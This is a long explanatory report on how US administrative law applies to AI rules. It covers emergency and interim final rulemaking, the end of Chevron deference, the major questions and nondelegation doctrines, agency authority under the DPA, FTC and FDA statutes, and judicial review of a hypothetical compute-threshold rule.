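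The other two grounds, "impracticable" and "contrary to the public interest", overlap considerably, and agencies use them mainly for emergencies. Courts want specific evidence that delay would cause harm. They have held that a deadline set by Congress is not enough by itself, so a 90-day deadline in an executive order on AI would hardly be enough either. A staff shortage alone doesn't suffice, though the D.C. Circuit accepted the combination of a tight deadline and a small staff in *Petry v. Block* (1984). Ordinary compliance costs also don't justify acting before comment. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court reasoned that new regulations nearly always cost somebody money, so agencies could always use that justification.

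### Comments after the rule

An agency that skips the ordinary process can issue three kinds of rule. The APA doesn't name any of them, but ACUS has long recommended the first two.

| Form | When it takes effect | When people can comment | What happens if they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | Usually at once | Afterwards | It stays in force while the agency considers the comments |
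| Direct final rule | After a comment period, if nobody objects | Before it takes effect | The agency withdraws it and starts the ordinary process |
| Immediately final rule | At once | Never | They can sue |

Direct final rules suit changes that an agency expects to be uncontroversial, such as correcting a reference in a reporting form. Agencies have traditionally used immediately final rules only when they had no choice, such as when removing a regulation that Congress had cancelled. For a contested AI rule, an agency in a hurry would normally choose an interim final rule.

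Many lower courts used to doubt that taking comments after issuing a rule could make up for not taking them before, since officials who have already issued a rule have a reason to defend it. Some judges asked for proof that the agency had kept an open mind. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). Three departments had issued interim rules that let more employers refuse to cover contraception, then taken comments and issued final rules. The Court held that the interim rules contained everything a proposal must contain, so the final rules were procedurally valid. It did not decide whether the departments had good cause to issue the interim rules before taking comments.

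An agency that issues an interim rule without first taking comments can replace it with a final rule before a court decides whether the agency had good cause to skip them. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed deadlines for steel plants in an interim rule, which was in effect for five months until the agency issued the final version in December. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot in July 2026, without deciding whether the rule was legal. It said it could offer "no meaningful relief" even if the agency had lacked good cause.

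Taking comments after issuing an interim rule makes up for skipping them beforehand only if the agency then issues a final rule, and many agencies don't. Bosch's *Interim Final Rules: Not So Interim* (2020), published by the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, checked whether agencies had followed interim rules with final ones. About 60% of the interim rules issued since the early 1990s had no final version, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz. The Congressional Research Service gives Bosch's figures by president as 69% under Obama and 82% in Trump's first term. The Trump figure probably overstates how many rules never became final, because those rules had at most four years to do so before Bosch counted them. But an interim rule binds the public while it stays in place, so an emergency duty for AI developers could easily last for years before the agency answers their comments.

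### How often agencies skip comment

In *Access Denied* (2025), the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 591 rules that six federal science agencies issued, rolled back or delayed between January 20 and July 31, 2025. The agencies took no comments on 182 of them, or about 31%. This figure covers only those six agencies, though people sometimes quote it as a figure for the whole administration.

It also doesn't show that agencies began skipping proposals more often. GAO studied rules from 2003 to 2010 across the government and found that agencies had published about 35% of major rules and 44% of the others without a proposal. They had claimed good cause for most of these, or roughly 27% of all rules in each group. Many such rules are routine and uncontroversial. The two studies cover different agencies and count different things, so comparing their figures can't establish a trend. The better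 evidence of a change since 2025 is in the reasons agencies gave and the importance of some of the rules, such as those on immigration appeals and discrimination.

### An emergency rule for a dangerous model

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into power grid control software with little human help. Two competitors expect to release similar models within weeks. The Commerce Department issues an interim final rule, effective immediately, that forbids the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the developer has tested it for this ability and put safeguards in place. Assume also that Congress has authorized the department to regulate such releases, because good cause excuses an agency only from procedural requirements and does not supply that authority.

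The department could point out that courts accept emergency rules based on documented dangers. The 1947 Attorney General's manual gives the example of an air-safety board whose accident investigation shows that a rule must change immediately. An appeals court upheld safety rules for helicopters in Hawaii that were issued without comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months. The harm need not have happened yet. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted an emergency vaccination rule for health workers that officials had based partly on an expected winter surge of COVID-19. A test showing that a model can already attack a power grid is arguably stronger evidence than a forecast.

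Advance notice could also prompt the conduct a rule is meant to prevent. During the 1970s oil crisis, courts let the government impose price controls without warning because sellers could have raised prices or held back oil before the controls began. The D.C. Circuit refused to extend that reasoning to pipeline construction in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline v. FERC* (1992), since companies can't build a pipeline quickly enough to finish before a new rule takes effect. Releasing a finished AI model is much closer to changing a price, because a developer could put the model's files online the day after an agency proposed a ban, and nobody could reliably get them back.

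A competing developer would answer that the department has regulated an entire industry on evidence about one model. The training threshold might cover large models that can't attack anything, and the department could perhaps have issued an order against the first developer instead. The department is also only predicting that companies would rush to release their models. The appeals court for the western states twice rejected a similar prediction that asylum seekers would hurry to the border, because almost any proposed restriction gives people a reason to act early. The department would need evidence that these companies were likely to rush their releases.

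The developer would also ask when officials first knew. Courts have rejected emergency claims after agencies waited six to eight months, although the Supreme Court tolerated two months of preparation for the vaccination rule. If earlier models had been getting steadily better at such attacks, the department could have proposed a rule a year earlier. Comments would also help with details such as which test to use and what counts as an adequate safeguard.

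The department would have a reasonable chance of defending a narrower rule in court. Such a rule could cover only models that show the dangerous ability in a specified test, expire after a few months, and be issued within weeks of the first test result. Expiring soon doesn't establish good cause on its own, but the D.C. Circuit has counted it in a rule's favor alongside other reasons. Judges would probably defer somewhat to the department's technical findings but decide for themselves whether those findings amount to good cause. A permanent licensing system for all large models would probably fail on the same evidence.

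A rule could stay in force for a while even if the agency's claim of good cause was weak. The groups that challenged the immigration rule won ten days after they sued, but that rule had a month's delay before it took effect. A developer facing an AI rule already in force would have to ask a court to suspend it immediately, and dispute the government's account of a danger to the power grid before anyone had examined the evidence in detail.

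## What did the end of Chevron deference change for AI rules?

The emergency rule in that example was based on the assumption that Congress had authorized the Commerce Department to regulate the release of AI models. Congress wrote most of the statutes that agencies use for AI to address other subjects, such as defense factories or dishonest advertising. Since Chevron deference ended in June 2024, judges have decided for themselves whether and how those statutes apply to AI, unless they find that Congress left the choice to the agency.

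### Chevron's two steps and their replacement

In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a whole factory could count as one "stationary source" of air pollution. The Clean Air Act did not settle whether the term meant the factory or each piece of equipment. In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's reading and set out a two-step test. First, a court asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court enforced Congress's answer. Second, if the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen.

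Suppose Congress requires developers to report the training of "advanced AI models" without defining the term. A developer further trains an existing model, and the Commerce Department considers the result a new advanced model. The developer disagrees. Under Chevron, the department would have won in court if both readings were reasonable. A later administration could have adopted the developer's reading and won too.

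The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference. A statute let the Commerce Department require fishing boats to carry observers but left unclear who paid them in some fisheries, and the department had told some boat owners to pay. The Court held that the APA, which requires reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", obliges judges to use their own judgment about what a statute means. Even an ambiguous statute has a single best reading, so judges can no longer accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. A judge would now decide whether further training produces a new "advanced AI model".

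The Court did not rule on the fishing requirement itself. A trial judge in Rhode Island upheld it again in July 2025 under the new test.

Judges may still give an agency's view some weight under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and how consistent it has been. An interpretation can be especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Agencies regulating AI will seldom have an early and consistent interpretation to cite. The health department, for example, created its duties for predictive tools and repealed them within three years. In the example, the Commerce Department's best support would be technical evidence, such as tests showing that further training can give a model dangerous abilities the original lacked.

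The end of Chevron deference also makes it harder for an agency to change its interpretation of a law. The Federal Communications Commission changed its legal classification of broadband several times as administrations changed. In January 2025, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled that one classification was correct and struck down the commission's net neutrality rules. The commission can't return to the other classification unless the Supreme Court disagrees or Congress changes the law. AI developers might welcome that stability, but an agency that had misjudged the technology would have less room to correct itself.

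Court decisions that upheld particular rules under Chevron remain precedents, though judges disagree about how much they protect those rules. Another 2024 case, *Corner Post*, lets a business challenge an old rule within six years of when the rule first injured it. A company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge an AI rule issued today. By late October 2026, the retailer that brought *Corner Post* had persuaded an appeals court to strike down the Federal Reserve's 21-cent cap on card swipe fees, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), which supports *Loper Bright*.

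### Discretion that Congress grants

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice. A court must then respect that choice if the grant is constitutional and the agency stayed within its limits and explained itself properly. The Court gave examples of such grants. Some statutes have an agency define a term. For instance, a nuclear safety law requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. Other statutes let an agency fill in the details of a program, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

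Congress could use the same technique for AI. The table shows three ways to write the reporting law.

| Wording | Who decides whether further training counts | How a developer could win |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI models", with no definition | The judge | Persuade the judge that its reading is better |
| "Advanced AI models, as the Secretary defines them by regulation" | The Commerce Department, within limits | Show that the definition covers models nobody could fairly call advanced, or that the department reasoned badly |
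| Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting all later training | Congress | Show that its model falls below the threshold |

The numerical version leaves the least to argue about, but Congress would have to pass another law to change the number. If the law instead lets the Secretary define the term, the department could update the threshold by notice and comment and still get deference in court. That flexibility matters a great deal for AI, where Congress "can hardly see a week in the future," as Justice Elena Kagan said during the argument in *Loper Bright*, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chevron Decision Will Impact Privacy and AI Regulations*.

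A general power to make rules probably isn't enough for an agency to receive deference from the courts. A panelist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said the grant must also give the agency some discretion. An AI bill should therefore state which terms the agency may define and which thresholds it may change. The Center for AI Policy's *Supreme Court’s Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* offered legislators model language for this soon after the ruling.

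Congress could also restore Chevron deference for a particular AI law, because the majority relied only on the APA, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Such a law would face a challenge, since Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Chevron was also unconstitutional. Expressly giving an agency the power to define particular terms is safer because the Court has already approved it.

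### Very large powers

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a very large power may need clearer statutory language than usual. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's use of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Court required "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of that importance and did not find it.

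In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered whether the major questions doctrine limits the President. He had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court ruled 6–3 against him because a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which he said has no exception for emergency statutes or foreign affairs. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan and the other two justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case.

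Law professor Ronald Levin concluded in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the major questions doctrine now looks weaker. He saw no sign that any justice in the majority would have voted differently without the doctrine. Max Sarinsky, who had filed a brief in the case, read the opinions as limiting the doctrine. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Yale Journal on Regulation), he counted at least five justices who would apply it, if at all, only to a power that is new, transforms the agency's role and has vast economic and political significance.

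Those counts are only limited reassurance for an agency planning a domestic AI rule. The three dissenters voted for the tariffs partly because they would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, but they accept it in domestic cases. Together with Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, six justices therefore accept some version of the doctrine for a rule on American developers. The Court has no majority on whether the doctrine applies to a rule justified by foreign threats.

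The tariff decision does less to weaken the stalled proposal on cloud customers, which relies on the same emergency law. That law lets the President "investigate" and "regulate" transactions involving foreign-owned property. Requiring a cloud company to check who its foreign customers are fits those words much better than taxing imports does. A challenger could still argue that an ordinary rental of computing power doesn't involve the kind of property Congress had in mind.

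A statute can also be too vague for the Constitution. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle that includes a general policy and limits on the agency's power. The Supreme Court kept this lenient test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), a case about a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Congress had told the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" for the purpose, and the Court read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The Court also allowed Congress to define the service as an "evolving level" that the FCC updates as technology advances, because the statute still limited the subsidies to essential, widely used and affordable services.

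An AI law could follow that model by letting an agency revise its list of dangerous abilities but limiting the list to, say, abilities that could help someone cause mass casualties. The Court has struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. But the opinions in that 2025 case emphasized that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, and another post on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog predicted that lower courts would develop this point. A law that let one official license every AI model "in the public interest" would be at greater risk of being struck down than one that let the same official collect reports.

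### Training-run reports and the Defense Production Act

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for reports on large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act or to study whether US industry can support national defense. The Institute for Law & AI noted that Congress has since expanded the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure protection.

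The department could make a strong argument from these words. "Appropriate" is one of the Court's examples of a term that gives an agency flexibility, and "in his discretion" is even clearer. The Department of Commerce (2024) cited the Act's purpose of preparing industry to support defense. Its proposal, as quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), also explained that officials might conclude from the reports that the government needed to invest in the defense industry to counter a model's dangerous abilities or to stop foreign adversaries from stealing models. The department has long surveyed defense suppliers under the same law.

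Under the existing rules for those surveys, though, nobody had to answer until the department sent one out, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). The proposal would have created an automatic duty to report every quarter. The reports would have covered cybersecurity and test results for dangerous abilities, which a safety regulator would want to know. A developer could argue that the department was using a law about defense supplies to build a permanent system for supervising civilian software.

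The department would probably have won on this point. The statute expressly covers reports, and the cost to a small number of large companies would be tiny compared with the stakes in the major questions cases. *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, agrees with the decision to overrule Chevron but still considers the Act's support for reporting unambiguous. It doesn't analyze the statute's text, but the text supports that conclusion fairly well. The result would be very different if the department used section 705 to forbid a training run or delay a model's release, because a power to collect information doesn't include a power to stop the activity.

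### The FTC and unfair or deceptive practices

The FTC has power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry. Congress chose broad words so that the agency could deal with new kinds of dishonesty, though lying about a chatbot's accuracy is a familiar kind. The agency can bring a case over such a lie without first writing a rule. If it wants a rule, section 18 of the FTC Act lets it "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must respect this kind of express power to define terms.

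Congress also limited the power. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Before proposing a rule, the agency must also have reason to believe the practice is prevalent.

The FTC's 2024 rule against selling fake product reviews, including ones written by AI, fits this text easily. A rule requiring every developer to test large models for their ability to help make biological weapons would probably fail. The agency could argue that an attack would injure consumers, who couldn't avoid it. But the victims would be hurt as members of the public, whether or not they had bought anything, and the harm would depend on a criminal's later act. The agency would also have trouble showing that a practice was prevalent if few companies could build such models.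 And it would be claiming a new role as a national security regulator, the sort of change that triggers the major questions doctrine.

Section 18 also requires more procedure than the APA, including an advance notice and, if someone asks, an informal hearing. These steps make it a slow way for the FTC to regulate AI, even where the agency's authority is secure. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions because the agency had left out a required preliminary analysis.

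### Medical devices

The medical-device law gives the health department, acting through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), some of the clearest authority over AI. Manufacturers must keep records and make reports "as the Secretary may by regulation reasonably require" to assure that devices are safe and effective. If the FDA required makers of software that reads chest X-rays to report each year on its accuracy at different hospitals, a court would have little reason to substitute its own view of which reports were useful, because the rule would be directly tied to the purpose Congress named. The statute would still require the agency to avoid undue burdens on manufacturers, and the court would separately review whether the agency gave good reasons for its choices.

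The FDA's authority is much less certain over products that may fall outside the legal definition of "device". Congress excluded some software that advises doctors, provided that the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A judge would decide what that exclusion means. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas relied on *Loper Bright* when he struck down an FDA rule that treated tests designed and used within a single laboratory as devices. He found that the tests were services, which fell outside the FDA's broad power over devices.

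The FDA would therefore probably win a case about reports from X-ray software but could easily lose one about a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms. The statutory definition depends partly on whether the product is intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company that advertised its chatbot for diagnosis would have a much weaker case than one that discouraged such use.

### Agencies' record in court

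Early predictions about the effects of *Loper Bright* differed. Before the decision, Bullock (2024) predicted in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that losing Chevron would dramatically affect regulation in several important areas. Justice Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would play "a commanding role" in every field of regulation, and gave AI development as an example. Dewey and Jenks (2024), in *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Doctrine, Expands Power of Judiciary*, quoted two Harvard law professors who disagreed about how well agencies would cope. Jody Freeman thought the decision made agencies' work harder at every stage, from adopting rules to enforcing them. Andy Mergen expected the government to win many cases because agencies know how to write rules that survive legal challenges.

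The earliest count of decisions citing *Loper Bright* gave the pessimists some support. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covered the first six months and included 10 decisions from the Supreme Court, 111 from federal appeals courts, 121 from federal trial courts that discussed the case seriously, and 28 from state courts. Lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84% of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60% of the time.

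That 84% can't be read as the share of new rules that are illegal, because opponents choose which rules to challenge. Several courts also reviewed the same Education Department rule on sex discrimination, so one controversial rule could account for several losses. Craig thought many of the rules would have failed under Chevron too. But she singled out attempts to apply twentieth-century statutes to twenty-first-century problems as something to watch, and most federal AI rules would do that.

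Goodwin and Holm (2026) later examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after Chevron deference ended. Their paper, *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, was written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors stronger regulation. They counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with its reading of the statute, even if the court rejected the rule for another reason.

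| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous term | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| **All cases** | **91** | **52 (57%)** |

For comparison, Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013. The 14-percentage-point difference suggests a real loss for agencies, although the two studies cover different courts and subjects. *Skidmore* made little difference in the newer cases. Courts considered its factors in 15 of the 49 decisions about ambiguous terms, and agencies won eight of those, about the same rate as in the rest.

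The 89% win rate probably exaggerates the benefit of writing discretion into AI statutes. Judges decide whether a statute grants discretion, and a judge who already thinks the agency is right may be more willing to find it. Goodwin and Holm noticed several terms that courts could have treated as discretionary but didn't. An explicit phrase such as "as the Secretary defines by regulation" would leave a judge less room to decide that the statute grants no discretion.

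Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer who supports the ruling, argued in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that agencies' lower win rate shows Chevron had encouraged them to exceed their powers. He also denied that respecting agencies' discretion revives Chevron, since judges must first decide for themselves where that discretion ends. A Justice Department attorney said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, according to Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026).

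The evidence so far favors Mergen's view for agencies in general, since they still win more than half of these cases. Agencies that regulate AI will probably do worse than average when they stretch an old statute to cover a new risk, and better when they work under a law like the one on medical devices. These counts omit rules that agencies narrowed or abandoned because their lawyers expected to lose, so the full effect on AI policy could be larger than the court record shows.

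### Loper Bright and the comment process

*Loper Bright* was also first on the list of decisions that President Trump gave agencies in April 2025, when he told them to repeal unlawful rules without public comment. In *Did Loper Bright Also Overturn Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Procedure?*, Coglianese and Walters found this ironic because the Court had wanted to limit agencies' power to interpret statutes, while the President was telling agencies to act on their own new interpretations with less procedure than before. They thought courts and others might stop him, but warned that otherwise the decision could increase the power of agencies under later presidents too.

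The reasoning in *Loper Bright* could also be used against the comment requirements that judges have added to the APA, a possibility Coglianese and Walters did not discuss. The Court rejected *Chevron* because it conflicted with the APA's text, and that text doesn't mention the *Portland Cement* duty to disclose technical studies. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in a 2008 appeals court opinion that the duty could not be reconciled with the statute. The Supreme Court had already removed one judge-made comment requirement in *Perez*, when it overturned a D.C. Circuit doctrine that made agencies take comments before changing a settled interpretation of their own regulations.

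A defender of the disclosure duty could answer that the APA requires agencies to let the public comment, and that this requirement is best read to include access to the evidence. If the Supreme Court disagreed, the Commerce Department could propose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations without releasing the study behind it. The department might finish the rule sooner, but outside researchers would have much less chance of finding a mistake in the study before the threshold became law.

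## How do courts test the reasons behind a finished rule?

If the Commerce Department finishes its rule and a developer thinks the study behind the 10²⁶ threshold is wrong, the developer can sue even if Congress plainly gave the department power to set the threshold. The APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and judges have interpreted those words as a test of the agency's reasons. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must decide whether the agency has the legal power to act before they apply this test.

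### The seat belt case

In 1977 the federal auto safety agency required new cars to have either airbags or belts that fasten automatically. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected airbags in 60% of cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars instead, mostly a kind that drivers could detach and leave detached. The agency, under a new administration, decided that the requirement might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion. It repealed the requirement, and insurance companies sued.

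In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found a federal agency's repeal of a car safety rule arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. The agency still thought airbags worked, but its explanation did not discuss that option. In court, lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons against airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The justices refused to consider those reasons because the agency had not given them itself.

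The opinion lists four failures that normally make a rule arbitrary. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example in a rule on training runs |
|---|---|
| Relying on factors Congress did not intend | The department raises the threshold to spare a company the President likes |
| Entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem | It never discusses whether a company could split one run into four |
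| Giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence | It asserts that no smaller model is dangerous, although its own study found three |
| Reaching a result too implausible to reflect expertise | It covers weather models and exempts the strongest chatbots |

Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court accepted the agency's doubts about surveys in which seat belt use had more than doubled. It also accepted that an agency may adopt or repeal a rule while the evidence is uncertain. But the agency has to explain the evidence it has and can't merely cite "substantial uncertainty". Officials writing AI rules will often have to work with uncertain evidence.

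The carmakers had argued that a repeal deserved the same lighter review as a decision not to regulate. The Court disagreed because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgment. Justice William Rehnquist, joined by three other justices, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reconsidering a rule's costs and benefits (discussed in Pierce 2026). But he too found the agency's failure to address airbags unlawful. An election can explain why an agency reconsiders a rule, but the agency must still address the evidence. The Transportation Department had first proposed automatic restraints in 1969. It later required them, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief.

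### Changes of policy and unanswered comments

In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), broadcasters challenged a decision by the Federal Communications Commission to treat single swear words as indecent after years of tolerating them. An appeals court had demanded a fuller explanation because the policy was new. The Supreme Court held that a new policy does not generally require one. An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that those reasons are better than the old ones. It owes a more detailed explanation when its new findings contradict the facts behind the old policy or when people have relied heavily on that policy.

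Failing to answer comments can endanger a rule as much as failing to explain a change. The EPA planned to cut ozone pollution drifting across state lines and calculated the most cost-effective controls for 23 states. Commenters asked what would happen if some states dropped out. Court orders in other cases then removed 12 states from the plan, and the EPA kept the same controls for the rest. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan. Justice Neil Gorsuch accepted that there might be a good reason for keeping the controls but could not find one in the published rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA’s “Good Neighbor” Emissions-Regulation Plan* (2024). Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the EPA's method probably didn't depend on the number of states and that nobody had raised the objection clearly.

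The Court was much more lenient a year later in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railroad in Utah after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). An appeals court faulted the board for not fully studying the extra oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage. All eight participating justices sided with the board. The majority told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on how far such a study should go.

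The decision concerned environmental studies, so its effect on AI rules is uncertain. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) describes it as unclear whether the Court clarified the existing standard, modified it or created a new one. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), treats the case as an early sign of what follows Chevron. But the majority tied its deference to the APA's general test, which it contrasted with the independent judgment that courts now use to interpret statutes. An agency writing AI rules could therefore quote the opinion when defending a technical choice.

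The agency would still have to make the choice openly. The railroad board identified the drilling and refining and explained why it went no further, while the EPA did not answer a question from commenters. An agency that names a difficulty and gives a sensible reason for its decision should do fairly well under either case.

### Who can sue, and when

A challenger has to wait for final agency action, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) must complete the agency's decision and have legal consequences. The published final rule passes this test, but a speech announcing that the Commerce Department might lower its threshold meets neither requirement.

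The challenger also needs standing, which means an injury that the agency's action caused and that a court could probably remedy. A developer that has to file reports has such an injury, but people who want more regulation often don't. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed relaxed rules on an abortion drug lacked standing, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 31, Issue 15* (2024). But losing money through somebody else's conduct can be enough. In 2025 the Court let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's electric-car rules because ending those rules would probably increase fuel sales, according to Oyez, a site that summarizes the Court's cases. A research group worried about dangerous models would probably struggle to challenge the repeal of an AI rule, but an insurer that pays for AI failures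 would have a better chance, as the insurers did in *State Farm*.

Most appeals courts counted the general six-year deadline for suing over a rule from the date of the rule until 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* that the deadline runs from the challenger's injury. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, had opened seven years after the card-fee rule it challenged. Other retailers had challenged the same rule within months of its issue and lost on appeal in 2014. The six justices in the majority responded to concerns about endless litigation by noting that Congress can choose a different deadline. Challenges to workplace safety standards, for example, must begin within 60 days of the standard's issue, and Congress could put the same limit in an AI law.

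### Stays, vacatur and remand

A court can stay a rule, suspending it while the case continues. *Ohio v. EPA* made stays easier to justify because the Court accepted unrecoverable compliance costs as irreparable harm, as Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* explains. AI developers' reporting costs would usually qualify.

If the challenger wins, courts have usually vacated the rule, which removes it for everyone. A court can instead leave the rule in force and send it back to the agency for a better explanation, which is called remand without vacatur. The D.C. Circuit chooses between the two by weighing the seriousness of the mistake against the disruption vacatur would cause. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit gave the Securities and Exchange Commission 30 days to repair a rule on share buybacks. The commission missed the deadline, and the court vacated the rule,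 partly because the commission had left comments unanswered. Cooley (2024) compares those comments with the ones in *Ohio*. Marotta notes in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* that the Supreme Court has never ruled on remand without vacatur, though *Seven County* might implicitly endorse it.

The Court may soon decide whether vacatur itself is lawful. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), it held that federal judges generally can't issue universal injunctions, which forbid the government to apply a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. The Court left vacatur under the APA undecided in a footnote, quoted in Lubbers's *Universal Injunctions Are Severely Limited, But What About Universal Vacatur?* The dispute is over the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful agency action. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative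 Procedure Act* reports that Gorsuch finds it odd that Congress would have put such a sweeping remedy in that section when another section deals with remedies. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reads the words as letting courts act against the rule itself.

Lower courts have mostly continued to vacate rules universally since *CASA*. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) describes one ruling that *CASA* restricts neither vacatur nor universal stays under the APA. In August 2026 the full Fifth Circuit upheld universal vacatur of two parts of a medical billing rule and reversed it for a third, as Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies’ No Surprises Act Rule* (2026) reported. On October 14 the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows universal vacatur. Supreme Court Report, a site that models the Court's docket,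 estimated a 76% chance that the Court would accept the petition in *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026).

If the administration wins, a developer that defeats the reporting rule might free only itself, while its competitors keep filing reports until they sue too. Challengers that a rule doesn't regulate would lose more. Corner Post pays card fees, but the fee rule binds the payment networks, so an order protecting Corner Post alone would be hard to design. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog, though, vacatur can survive *CASA* where a plaintiff needs it for complete relief.

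### A compute threshold in court

Suppose Congress requires reports on "advanced AI models, as the Secretary defines them by regulation". In 2027 the Commerce Department tests 40 models and finds that 10 can break into computer systems. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover 10 models, including eight that can break in. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover 25 models, including all 10 that can. The lower threshold would therefore add two models that can break in and 13 that can't.

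The department could defend either number. Courts ask whether a choice falls within a "zone of reasonableness", a phrase the Supreme Court used in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The Court also held in that case that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. To defend 10²⁶, the department would need the test results in its record, including those for the two dangerous models that this number doesn't cover, and an estimate of what reporting costs. It would have to explain why it uses computation at all. One good reason is that a company can estimate computation before training, when there is no model to test yet. The department would also have to discuss the lower number and answer serious comments about split runs and later training.

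The wording of this law gives a developer only a weak argument that the real disagreement is over the meaning of "advanced", which judges decide for themselves. But the boundary between technical judgment and legal interpretation is contested. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *SCOTUS's GVR in American Gas* (2026) describes a dispute over that boundary in a case about furnace efficiency standards that the Supreme Court sent back to the D.C. Circuit in June 2026.

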